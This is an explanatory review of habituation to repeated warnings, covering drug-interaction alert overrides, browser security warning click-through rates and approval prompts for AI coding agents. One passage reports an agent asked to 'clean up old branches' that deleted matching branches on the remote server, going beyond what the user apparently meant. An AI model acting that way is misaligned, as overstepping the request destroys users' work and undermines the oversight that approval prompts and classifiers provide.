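# Habituation to repeated warnings: clinical alerts, security prompts and approvals of AI agent actions

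## What are these warnings, and what does it mean to habituate to them?

Habituation is a decrease in response to a stimulus caused by repeated exposure to it, rather than by sensory or muscle fatigue. Software creates the conditions for habituation by repeatedly interrupting people with the same few messages. Clinicians who prescribe drugs, people who browse the web or install apps and, more recently, developers who supervise AI agents dismiss many of these messages, and researchers in each field have suspected that repetition is the cause. This is hard to check because people also dismiss warnings when the warnings are wrong, when they have no time to read them, or when they click "OK" automatically, and a log of clicks doesn't show which reason applied.

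### Three settings

Suppose a physician orders ibuprofen, a common painkiller, for a patient who already takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Taking both raises the risk of bleeding. The prescribing software checks the new order against the patient's other drugs, finds the pair in its database and interrupts the physician by opening a box over the order form. This box is a drug-interaction alert, which warns that two of a patient's drugs may interact harmfully. Continuing with the order despite the alert is called an override, and the override rate is the share of displayed alerts that clinicians override. An override can be justified, for example when the physician has weighed the bleeding risk and plans to monitor the patient, but a physician who has not read the alert can override it with the same click. A pharmacist or nurse may still catch a mistake afterwards.

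On the web, visitors don't control what triggers a warning. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a digital document that the browser checks before it loads a page. If the certificate has expired or belongs to another site, the browser displays a warning instead of the page. An attacker may have intercepted the connection, or an administrator may have forgotten to renew the certificate, and the visitor has few ways to tell which. Adherence means doing what a warning advises, which in this case is leaving the site. Clicking through means loading the page despite the warning, and an attacker may then obtain any password the visitor types there.

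Phones and browsers also show permission prompts, dialogs that ask a person to allow or deny an action by an app, a website or an AI agent. For example, a map app may ask for the user's location. The app's developer chooses when the dialog appears, and it interrupts whatever the user was doing. Because the dialog recommends neither answer, a user who refuses by reflex is paying as little attention as one who consents by reflex, though refusing usually does less harm.

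The newest setting is the coding agent, a program built on a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the original default settings of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, require approval for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), so a developer cannot start a large task and walk away. Here the agent's action triggers the prompt, which halts the agent's work and interrupts whatever the developer has turned to in the meantime. The command runs as soon as the developer approves it.

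Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. This is overreach, when an agent goes beyond what the user asked for. A developer reading the prompt for such a command has to notice that the word "remote" does not belong there.

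Manual prompts are no longer always the default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several subscription plans would start from 14 August in a mode where an automated classifier reviews the actions. Enterprise and API customers kept manual approval as their default for the time being. On the other plans, manual prompts return when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in one session.

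In all three settings, the designer can also take the choice away with a hard stop, a warning that the user cannot dismiss to continue with the action. Without one, safety depends on whether a person pays attention to the message, which habituation makes less likely.

### The characteristics of habituation

Psychologists defined habituation long before software had dialog boxes. Thompson and Spencer published nine characteristics of it in 1966, which Florida State University's course handout *Characteristics of Habituation* reproduces. In August 2007, researchers who study habituation in many species met to review the list. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009), which came out of that meeting, changed few of the items in substance and added a tenth, on long-term habituation.

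Schmid, Wilson and Rankin (2015), in *Habituation mechanisms and their importance for cognitive function*, restrict the term "habituation" to declines in response that are not caused by sensory adaptation or muscle fatigue. A rat that stops jumping at a noise only because its legs are tired has not habituated. Experiments with warnings face a related problem, which is that participants may tire of the whole session. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, addressed this by mixing images that each participant saw only once with images that appeared six times, since general tiredness should dull the response to both.

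The response falls with each repetition until it reaches a stable level. The decline is often exponential, with the largest drops in the first few repetitions. Frequent repetition makes the decline faster or deeper. Weak stimuli lose their effect sooner than strong ones, and Rankin and colleagues note that very intense stimuli may produce no noticeable decline at all. A grey box on a screen is presumably a weak stimulus compared with the startling noises used in early habituation research.

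If the stimulus stops for a while, the response recovers at least in part (spontaneous recovery). After several rounds of repetition and recovery, the response declines faster or further, and some forms of habituation last for hours, days or weeks. A clinician back from two weeks' leave is therefore likely to read the first alerts more carefully than before the leave, but to become less careful sooner than a newcomer would.

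Repetition still has effects after the response has reached its lowest level. For example, Rankin and colleagues note that it can delay the onset of spontaneous recovery. Seeing an alert another hundred times may therefore harm even a prescriber who already ignores it, because a break would then help less. An experimenter who measures only the current dismissal rate would miss this effect.

Habituation spreads from one stimulus to others like it, which the 1966 list describes as generalization. The 2009 revision emphasizes that the decline is also partly specific to the stimulus, and describes a test, which is to present a second, novel stimulus and compare the responses. Generalization is dangerous for warnings because, if a trivial alert and a grave one share the same box, colour and buttons, inattention learned on the trivial alert can carry over to the grave one. Two design ideas follow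 fairly directly. Tiering shows warnings of different severity in different ways and reserves interruption for the gravest. A polymorphic warning looks different each time the software displays it.

Something new can also revive the response to the old stimulus, which is called dishabituation. It is easy to confuse with specificity. People who look carefully at a redesigned warning show specificity, because they have not habituated to the new design. Dishabituation would mean that they also look more carefully at the next ordinary warning, which they had stopped reading. The effect weakens each time the same interruption is repeated, so designers who rely on surprise should expect it to become less effective.

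### Why the response falls

Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, explained these patterns with a dual-process theory. They proposed that a repeated stimulus sets off two processes in the central nervous system: habituation, which weakens the response, and sensitization, which strengthens it. The two develop independently and together determine the observed behaviour. The evidence came from a leg reflex in cats with a severed spinal cord, the startle response of intact rats to noise, and physiological recordings that suggested each process has separate neural machinery. Prescott (1998), in *Interactions between Depression and Facilitation within Neural Networks*, adds that a strong enough stimulus can make the response rise temporarily before it declines, or cause a lasting rise instead.

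A steady response is therefore weak evidence that nobody has habituated, because an alarming red warning could be losing attention through habituation while gaining it through sensitization. The theory also treats dishabituation as a burst of sensitization on top of habituation that remains in place. If so, a startling message would make people more alert for a while and do little more. However, Schmid and colleagues report that Steiner and Barry, who studied changes in the electrical properties of people's skin, concluded that the new stimulus disrupts habituation itself, to a degree that depends on arousal. Schmid and colleagues consider it debatable how far that finding extends to other senses and pathways.

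Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* that researchers agree on the characteristics of habituation much more than on the theory. The paper favors a model by the psychologist Allan Wagner, in which the mind represents a stimulus as a large set of elements. In the paper's simulations, a stimulus activates 80% of the elements that are at rest. At each later moment, a tenth of the active elements enter a refractory state, where the stimulus cannot activate them, and only 2% of the refractory elements return to rest. A second presentation 32 moments after the first therefore has fewer resting elements to activate, and activity peaks at about half its first level. After a long enough pause, nearly all the elements are at rest again, which accounts for spontaneous recovery.

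In the model, a decline that lasts from one day to the next involves a second mechanism. The surroundings become associated with the stimulus and move some of its elements into the refractory state before it arrives. If that is right, a prescriber's usual workstation helps to weaken the response to the alert. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can be specific to the context in which it took place, but Schmid and colleagues describe a study of mice whose long-term habituation to startling stimuli did not depend on context. If context does matter, laboratory experiments might underestimate habituation at home, because people who have stopped reading warnings on their own laptops might start again in an unfamiliar laboratory.

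Most of the list comes from studies of reflexes, such as leg flexion in cats and startle in rats, but prescribing a drug is not a reflex. Habituation matters for warnings because it affects attention. Turatto argues that sudden visual onsets capture attention less with repetition because people habituate to them, and a dialog box is a sudden visual onset. A warning that no longer attracts attention cannot inform a decision. Researchers need to measure whether this has happened, but Kirwan and colleagues observe that those in computer security have frequently inferred habituation without measuring it. The more direct measures are eye movements and repetition suppression, a smaller brain response to a repeated stimulus.

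### Other causes of dismissal

An experimenter can test for habituation by replacing the familiar warning, late in a session, with one that gives the same message in an unfamiliar form, and checking whether people's attention returns. If it does not, at least four other causes could explain the inattention. These causes can also operate alongside habituation, so a return of attention does not rule them out.

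Habituation is most often confused with habit. A habit is a learned action, such as clicking "OK", that a familiar cue triggers with little thought. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) place habituation at the attention stage of processing a warning and habit at the behaviour stage. They also note that a habit forms when an act repeatedly brings a satisfactory result, as when a click lets the person continue working, whereas habituation requires no act. Somebody can therefore read a whole warning and still press the usual button out of habit. Swapping the positions of a warning's two buttons, with nothing else changed, tests for habit, because a person acting from habit will press where the usual button used to be.

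Overload means that a person has more demands on their attention than they can meet. A doctor with a full waiting room and a ringing phone may skip a kind of alert they have never seen before, and repetition cannot be the cause. Researchers can test for overload by reducing the other work, keeping the warnings the same, and checking whether responses improve.

The word "fatigue" blurs this distinction. Alert fatigue is the clinical term for when people respond less well to alerts and the decline is blamed on the alerts' number or irrelevance. It has no agreed measure. Approval fatigue is when people scrutinize repeated requests to approve an AI agent's actions less and less. Anthropic describes it as what happens when people, after much clicking, "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Both terms describe an outcome without specifying its cause. The word "fatigue" also suggests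 tiredness, which may well contribute but is not what experimental psychologists mean by habituation.

Vigilance is the capacity to keep watching for something that rarely happens. It tends to decline over a long watch even when hardly any signals come, so a radar operator can lose vigilance at an empty screen, with no repeated signal to habituate to. Researchers can distinguish this decline from habituation by comparing people who have worked equally long but seen different numbers of warnings, since habituation depends on the number of warnings rather than the time worked. Recovery after a break is consistent with both explanations, because rest restores vigilance too. In an ordinary coding session, the hours and the number of prompts rise together, so usage records alone will rarely show which explanation is correct.

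The remaining cause is a reasoned judgement that the warning is wrong. The physician from the first example may know that this patient has taken the same two drugs before, under supervision and without bleeding. In that case, the physician has paid attention to the warning and decided to dismiss it. One can test for this by inserting a warning about a real danger that the person has the knowledge to recognise. People who are judging each case will heed it, unlike those who have stopped reading.

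That test cannot distinguish habituation from a deliberate policy of ignoring warnings. After a hundred useless warnings of one kind, a person may decide to stop reading that kind altogether. The decision may be sound, but when the danger is real, the person will click through the warning just as a habituated person would. Announcing that the warnings have become accurate might help distinguish the two. Vance and colleagues describe habituation as involuntary and outside conscious awareness, so the announcement should change a deliberate policy more readily than it restores a dulled response.

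### How often a warning is right

Whether it makes sense to stop reading warnings depends on how often they have been false alarms, meaning warnings about cases that pose no danger. The positive predictive value is the share of warnings shown that concern a real danger, so a high value means that few of them are false alarms. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases, such as orders or agent actions, that are dangerous.

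Engineers often report a different figure, the false-positive rate, which Anthropic defines for its classifier as the fraction of harmless actions that the classifier blocks. Nearly all warnings can be false even when this rate is low, because if danger is rare, a small share of the harmless cases can outnumber the dangerous ones. A permission prompt that appears before every command has a positive predictive value equal to the base rate of danger among those commands. Anthropic says that most of its prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

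Researchers can disagree about what counts as a real danger. Two drugs may have a well-documented interaction that hardly matters for a patient on a low dose. A researcher who counts an alert about that interaction as correct will calculate a higher positive predictive value than one who counts only alerts that were useful to the prescriber.

False alarms and habituation are also hard to separate. Vance and colleagues describe habituation as filtering out stimuli that have not led to relevant outcomes in the past. A long run of false alarms fits that description, and it is also good evidence that the next warning will be false.

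## How often do clinicians override drug-interaction alerts, and how many overrides are mistakes?

Clinicians override about 80% to 90% of drug-interaction alerts, according to pooled estimates. By 2006, published override rates for drug safety alerts of all kinds already ranged from 49% to 96%. The share of overrides that are mistakes is much less certain. Researchers who checked patients' records have classed anything from a few percent to nearly all of the overrides as wrong, partly because they sampled different alerts and used different criteria.

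### Pooled override rates

The highest estimate comes from a Brazilian meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier results. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined data from 16 articles and found that physicians overrode 90% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated the rate at 79.8% (interval 73.0% to 86.7%). This second paper is an unreviewed preprint from November 2025 and does not seem to have appeared in a journal since.

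*Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, 2022) collected 34 studies without averaging their results, and found override rates from 55% to 98%. Its table shows little sign of improvement over time. In Washington State, for example, prescribers overrode 88% of alerts in a study published in 2002, 87% in one from 2008 and 95% in one from 2014.

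The two averages differ at least partly because they cover different studies. Villa Zapata and colleagues list a Maryland hospital where prescribers overrode 98% of alerts, but the highest rate in the preprint is 95.7%, so the preprint can't include that hospital's figure. The preprint also includes 18 studies of ways to reduce alert fatigue, and prescribers may override fewer alerts where a hospital has removed the least useful ones. This can't fully explain the gap, because the Brazilian meta-analysis also covered systems that had cut their alerts substantially and still averaged 90%. The two intervals overlap slightly, so chance may account for some of the gap.

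Neither average is a reliable guide to the rate at any particular hospital. The Brazilian meta-analysis reports an I² of 100%, which means that nearly all the variation between its studies goes beyond what chance would produce. I² is (Q − df)/Q, where Q is the sum of the studies' squared distances from their average, each weighted by the study's precision, and df is the number of studies minus one. With 16 studies, Q would be around 15 if they differed only by chance, but it has to be at least 3,000 for I² to round to 100%.

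I² is so high partly because the studies are very large. The largest in Villa Zapata and colleagues' table covers about 3.1 million alerts at ten American sites, where prescribers overrode 91%. If each alert were an independent observation, the margin of error would be about 0.03 percentage points. With margins that small, I² would be close to 100% even if every hospital had a rate between 88% and 92%. A high I² therefore shows that the differences between hospitals are real, while the range of rates shows that they are also large. The interval of 85% to 95% describes the uncertainty about the average, and many individual hospitals fall outside it.

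The low end of Villa Zapata and colleagues' range is uncertain because two papers in their table give different override counts for what are evidently the same alerts. Both papers report on 24,849 alerts over 36 months at two sites in Massachusetts, but one counts 14,966 overrides (60%) and the other 13,766 (55%). The range starts at the lower figure, which is 55.4% to one decimal place and is also the lowest rate in the preprint.

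### Why hospitals differ

Villa Zapata and colleagues attribute the variation to several causes, including inconsistent definitions of an override and differences in how the software presents alerts. The Massachusetts system, for example, presents alerts at three levels, which Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) describe in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* For a life-threatening interaction, the prescriber must discontinue one of the drugs to proceed. For the least serious interactions, the software displays a message without interrupting. Only the middle level interrupts and offers a choice between cancelling the order and overriding the alert. If the hospital moved a commonly overridden interaction out of the middle level, its override rate would fall even if prescribers behaved exactly as before.

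Override rates can also vary within one hospital. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) includes a Korean study in which physicians overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on the general wards. Emergency physicians have less time, but they also give more single doses and watch their patients more closely, so the gap could reflect haste, sound judgement or both.

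The override rate also depends on how an override is defined. The software records one when the prescriber clicks past the alert, so a prescriber who then lowers the dose, as the alert recommended, still counts towards the rate.

### How reviewers judge an override

Researchers judge whether an override was a mistake by comparing it with the patient's record. Poly and colleagues describe the usual procedure in the 23 studies they reviewed. A group of physicians, pharmacists and nurses writes criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines, earlier publications and their own experience. Reviewers, often pharmacists, then apply the criteria to the records for a sample of overrides and settle disagreements by discussion.

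The reviewers usually agree. Studies measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The values in Poly and colleagues' review run from 0.79 to 0.97. High agreement means that the reviewers applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong.

How many overrides count as mistakes depends heavily on the criteria, as Slight and colleagues' study of primary care shows. They first screened 496 overrides by the pair of drugs involved, and classed an override as inappropriate if the pair raised the risk of certain harms, such as seizures or a sharp fall in blood pressure. One such pair was sildenafil, for erectile dysfunction, and tamsulosin, for an enlarged prostate. Both can lower blood pressure. If a physician knew this, chose a low dose and warned the patient about dizziness, the override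 would still have counted as inappropriate, because the screening was based only on the drug pair.

On this basis, 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) were appropriate. Slight and colleagues then found from the records that in 214 of those 338 cases the prescriber had done what the override implied, such as ordering a blood test. If an override counts as appropriate only when the follow-up takes place, the share falls from 68% to 43% of all 496 overrides.

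Whichever criteria they use, reviewers assess only the decision to override, so overriding a useless alert counts as appropriate even if the clinician never read it. An inappropriate override can come from a clinician who read a useful alert carefully but misjudged the risk. Poly and colleagues also point out that the reviews depend entirely on what the records contain, so reviewers may judge an override inappropriate because the clinician had a good reason but didn't write it down.

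### How many overrides were mistakes

In a preprint, O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranges from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. These extremes probably reflect what researchers measured more than how well clinicians prescribed. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, an evaluation at a large teaching hospital, also reports a figure of 3.2%, for the share of reviewed overrides that led a pharmacist to make a recommendation. If the preprint's minimum comes from this evaluation, it counts only overrides where a pharmacist saw a reason to step in, which is a stricter test than failing a list of criteria.

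At the other end of the range, Poly and colleagues list an intensive-care study in which none of the overrides of interaction alerts were appropriate. The study assessed only 15 such overrides, according to Villa Zapata and colleagues' table. The researchers had selected overrides for which the prescriber gave the reason "inaccurate warning", so these were an unusual group.

Larger studies give less extreme results. Nanji and colleagues examined three years of medication alerts at a teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode about three-quarters of the alerts for allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 40% of all the overrides were inappropriate. Poly and colleagues' review breaks down these overrides by alert type, reporting that 98% were appropriate for duplicate-drug alerts but only 62% for interaction alerts.

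The table below shows interaction-alert results from five studies in Poly and colleagues' review. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate. Its figures are valid only if the reviewed overrides were typical of the rest.

| Setting and period | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Mistaken overrides per 100 alerts shown |
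|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital inpatients, 2009–2012 | 68.2% | 62.0% | 26 |
| Intensive care, 2009–2011 | 56.3% | 84.0% | 9 |
| Intensive care, 2016–2017 | 91.9% | 82.0% | 17 |
| Primary care, 2009–2011 (Slight and colleagues) | 60.0% | 68.2% | 19 |
| Outpatients, 2009–2011 (Nanji and colleagues) | 60.2% | 12.0% | 53 |

Clinicians overrode alerts most often in intensive care in 2016–2017, but they made fewer mistakes per alert there than they did for hospital inpatients, where the override rate was much lower. A hospital that ranked its departments by override rate could therefore rate a department as worse than another even though it made fewer mistakes per alert.

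The two intensive-care rows come from the same hospital, which replaced its own prescribing software with a commercial product in 2015. The number of alerts then rose about fivefold. Clinicians overrode 56% of interaction alerts before the change and 92% after it, while the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate barely changed. Most of the additional overrides were therefore probably appropriate, although the researchers reviewed a different mix of alerts in each period.

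The studies in the last two rows cover the same years, report almost the same override rate and share several researchers, yet 68% of overrides were rated appropriate in one and 12% in the other. Sampling may explain some of the difference. Slight and colleagues took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, who may be unusually careless or may treat patients who need risky drug combinations. The criteria for an appropriate override may explain more, since Slight and colleagues' own result changes substantially depending on whether follow-up is counted. Neither figure can serve as a general estimate of how often prescribers err.

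Secondary reporting also adds some errors. Poly and colleagues give the override rate in Slight and colleagues' study as 60% in one table and 53.4% in another. In the original paper, 53.4% is the share of sampled overrides that involved the ten most common pairs of drug classes.

### Harm after an override

A mistaken override does no harm if a pharmacist catches it or the patient happens to tolerate the drugs. Few studies have checked what happened to patients after an override; only five of the 44 in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes.

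The most detailed evidence comes from intensive care. In *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in the intensive care unit*, Wong, Amato and colleagues (2017) reviewed more than 47,000 overridden medication alerts. The vast majority of the overrides were appropriate and did no harm. The researchers identified seven adverse drug events (injuries from a medication), which were more likely when the override was a mistake.

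The same group then ran a prospective study, which produced the 2016–2017 figures in the table. They selected 2,448 overrides of several alert types, and reviewers looked for adverse drug events where the patient had received the drug. Poly and colleagues report 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. For interaction alerts alone, the rates were 11.4 and 2.0. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high for inappropriate overrides. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with an intensive-care stay 2.25 days longer.

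These results suggest that the reviewers' judgements have some validity, but the results probably overstate the effect of the override itself. The comparison is based on 56 events, and the reviewers considered only four of them definite. The others could have had another cause, such as the illness that brought the patient into intensive care.

The method is also partly circular. Most of the interaction alerts concerned drugs that lengthen the QTc interval, a measurement from the heart tracing that indicates a risk of dangerous rhythms when it is long. The reviewers considered the patient's initial QTc when judging the override, and they counted a QTc above 500 milliseconds as an adverse event. A patient who started with a long QTc was therefore more likely to have an override classed as inappropriate, and also more likely to cross the threshold whatever the prescriber did.

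Villa Zapata and colleagues cite a study with a smaller difference, in which adverse events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. All of this evidence is observational, so it links inappropriate overrides to harm but doesn't show how many injuries clinicians would have prevented by following the alerts. Patients also sometimes come to harm after overrides that reviewers consider appropriate, because a justified override can still carry risk.

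### The reasons clinicians record

Many systems ask prescribers why they are overriding an alert, but the answers may not easily separate judgement from inattention. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, compared the options at ten American sites. They counted 177 different reasons, with between 3 and 100 at each site. Some had nothing to do with drug interactions. Three categories covered 78% of all overrides: the prescriber would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk.

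Each of these reasons could be true, but the prescriber usually has to pick one before the order can go ahead, and someone who wants to dismiss the alert will pick whichever is quickest. When giving a reason is optional, many people don't give one. Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007) found in *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* that 53% of providers gave no clinical justification for overriding alerts about critical interactions.

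"Will monitor" is the hardest override reason to interpret, because the prescriber is promising to do something later. It is also very common. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) report that it was the leading reason at a Saudi hospital where physicians overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. Wright and colleagues note that monitoring usually requires another step after the override, such as ordering a test, which the prescriber has to remember. With some other reasons, the prescriber passes the responsibility to a colleague who often cannot see the reason given.

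Slight and colleagues checked whether prescribers who overrode an alert with the reason "will monitor as recommended" actually did the monitoring. They set a time limit for each test, for example three days for methotrexate, a drug that can damage the bone marrow, and two weeks for the heart drug digoxin. Of 121 such overrides that were otherwise appropriate, only 43 (35.5%) were followed by the monitoring in time. Prescribers who said they would adjust the dose followed through more often, in 21 of 35 cases (60%).

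In 80 cases the prescriber had chosen "other" and left the explanation blank. Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of these, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. That is a higher share than for any other answer, but the percentages are not strictly comparable, because this is an easier test than checking for a blood test within three days. Still, prescribers may have a good reason even when they don't give one, and they may not follow through when they say they will take a precaution.

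A promised test that never took place does not prove inattention either. The prescriber may have read the alert, meant to order the test and forgotten, or the patient may have missed the appointment. Recorded reasons show only what prescribers selected in order to continue, so researchers would have to observe them at the time to learn whether they read the alert.

### Reading a high override rate

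A high override rate alone does not show inattention or harm, because the alerts may deserve to be overridden. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts physicians frequently overrode. Only 28 were clinically relevant, a positive predictive value of 7.3%. A physician who obeyed every alert would have changed about thirteen sound orders for each order that needed a second look. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts they expected to be less relevant, so the 7.3% figure does not apply to medication alerts in general.

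Alerts about severe interactions can be just as unhelpful. At the teaching hospital where pharmacists made a recommendation in 3.2% of reviewed overrides, prescribers had overridden 88.2% of 38,409 alerts the software classed as very severe. Nearly half of all the alerts concerned one combination, a newer oral anticoagulant with an injected heparin. Both prevent blood clots, and taking them together can cause serious bleeding. But the software checked for overlap over too long a period, so it could flag patients who were only switching from one drug to the other.

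A high override rate also doesn't show that an alert is useless. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) examined whether a Dutch hospital could safely switch off the interaction alerts that its physicians overrode most. Switching them off for the whole hospital proved problematic because physicians differed in what they knew about the drugs and departments differed in how they routinely monitored patients. For example, a specialist who checks potassium levels every morning doesn't need an alert about potassium, but a colleague on another ward may depend on it.

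Researchers still rely on the override rate despite these problems. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of clinical alerts. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences on how clinicians engage with alerts. A hospital would have to assess a sample of responses soon after introducing an alert and further samples over the following months. The proposal is untested, and such a fall could have causes other than repetition, but the measure would distinguish clinicians who have become worse at responding from those who were overriding useless alerts from the start.

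## How often do people click through browser warnings and permission dialogs?

Clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts almost everywhere, but browser users respond very differently to different warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013, *Alice in Warningland*) recorded responses to more than 25 million security warnings on people's own computers. In spring 2013, users of two browsers clicked through between 7% and 70% of warnings, depending on the browser and the type of danger. Earlier laboratory studies had mostly found higher rates. Browser makers have since redesigned many of the warnings, so both sets of figures are out of date.

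### Laboratory studies of phishing and certificate warnings

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, tested whether browser warnings protect people from phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal passwords and other personal details. They recruited participants in Pittsburgh for what they said was a study of online shopping. Each participant used their own credit card to buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap electronic item from an eBay seller. After each purchase, the experimenter sent a forged email that appeared to come from the shop and asked the participant to check that the order had gone through. The email said the order would be cancelled unless the participant followed a link, which led to an imitation login page.

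Most participants then saw one of three warnings. The active warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 interrupted them and made them choose whether to continue. Internet Explorer's passive warning was a small box that they could only close. A control group used older browsers and saw no warning.

| Group | Participants | Opened a forged link | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|---|
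| Firefox, active warning | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active warning | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive warning | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| No warning | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The passive warning made no measurable difference. It could take five seconds to appear, and participants who were already typing closed it by accident. Six of the ten participants missed it at least once for this reason, which is unrelated to habituation. Of the 39 people who encountered an active warning, 30 (77%) did not give out their details. The paper's headline figure is slightly higher, at 79%.

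Egelman and colleagues attributed much of the difference between the two active warnings to habituation. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer used a similar page for expired certificates, so many participants probably mistook the phishing warning for a less serious one. Participants who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it (a correlation of 0.51), and one explained, "Oh, I always ignore those". They were also less likely to read it completely (−0.31).

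These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they appear to combine all the participants who noticed a warning, whichever browser they used. Firefox users rarely recognised their warning and never ignored it, so any other advantage of the Firefox design would also produce a correlation between recognising a warning and ignoring it. The Firefox warning was also clearer. 17 of 20 Firefox users understood what it meant, compared with 10 of the 19 who saw the active Internet Explorer warning.

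The participants' explanations also don't show whether they ignored warnings out of habituation or reasoned dismissal. All but three of those who ignored a warning said they didn't trust it. One remembered that every earlier warning of this kind had been a false positive, which could lead to either.

Participants who adhered to a warning had not always read it. Two people in the active Internet Explorer group closed the warning at once, went back to the email and clicked the link again. They did this four or five times without reading the warning, and concluded that the website was broken. In the table, they are among those the warning protected.

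Certificate warnings stopped fewer people in the laboratory. Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, asked 100 participants to look up information on websites, including their bank's and a university library's, and displayed a certificate warning on the way. Akhawe and Felt summarise the results:

| Browser | Clicked through at the bank | Clicked through at the library |
|---|---|---|
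| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |

In every browser, participants were a little more cautious on the bank's website, where a stolen password would do them more harm. But the groups were so small that a gap of five or ten percentage points amounts to two or three participants at most. The gap is much larger between Firefox 2, which used a dialog box, and Firefox 3, which replaced it with a full-page warning.

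An earlier experiment gives more direct evidence that people didn't read the warning. As Akhawe and Felt recount, Dhamija and colleagues asked 22 people in 2006 to tell genuine websites from phishing sites, and displayed a certificate warning on the last one. Although the participants knew they were supposed to look for signs of danger, fifteen quickly clicked through without reading the warning, and only one participant could later describe its contents. They saw the warning only once in the experiment, so their inattention might have come from years of seeing similar dialog boxes or from a dislike of technical text.

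### Click-through on people's own computers

Akhawe and Felt used telemetry, data that a browser sends to its maker from users who have agreed to share it, to count how often users saw each warning and how often they continued to the page. They studied warnings about phishing, certificates and malware, which is software that harms or takes over a computer. They left out hard stops.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
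|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six warnings. The Firefox certificate figure is the least reliable because it comes from users of a test version and the sample was small. The whole sample of Firefox certificate warnings was about 11,000, compared with 16.7 million for Chrome.

Click-through rates can depend heavily on which warnings researchers count. Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through only 4.3% of all Firefox certificate warnings, but 33.0% of those that filled the tab. Many of the warnings in the full count appeared inside frames, parts of a page that load content from elsewhere, where users may not notice them. A low click-through rate can therefore mean that people heeded a warning or that they never saw it.

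Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users, and several differences between the browsers could explain this. One is that Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks mattered much, because about 85% of users who opened Firefox's final dialog went on to confirm it. Users also bypassed Chrome's malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took more clicks. Perhaps people decide once and don't reconsider when they have to click again.

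Chrome also didn't let users bypass a fifth of its certificate warnings, mainly on important sites such as PayPal, compared with only 1% in Firefox. Click-through rates exclude these warnings, so if people are more careful on such sites, Firefox's rate includes many cautious decisions that Chrome users had no chance to make. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers' rates.

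Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, permanently by default, whereas Chrome displayed the warning on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one site after a warning and visits a second site nine times despite the warning. In Firefox, this person sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, the same person takes the same risk but sees ten warnings and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%.

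Chrome's policy could also have raised the click-through rate by causing habituation, since its users saw more repeated warnings. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger, 2016) followed up this question with a field experiment over several months. It compared six policies for how long a browser should remember a decision to click through a warning, and the results differed substantially. Weinberger argues that repeating a warning the user considers a false alarm makes the browser less trustworthy without improving security, although storing decisions permanently would make a single mistake permanent too.

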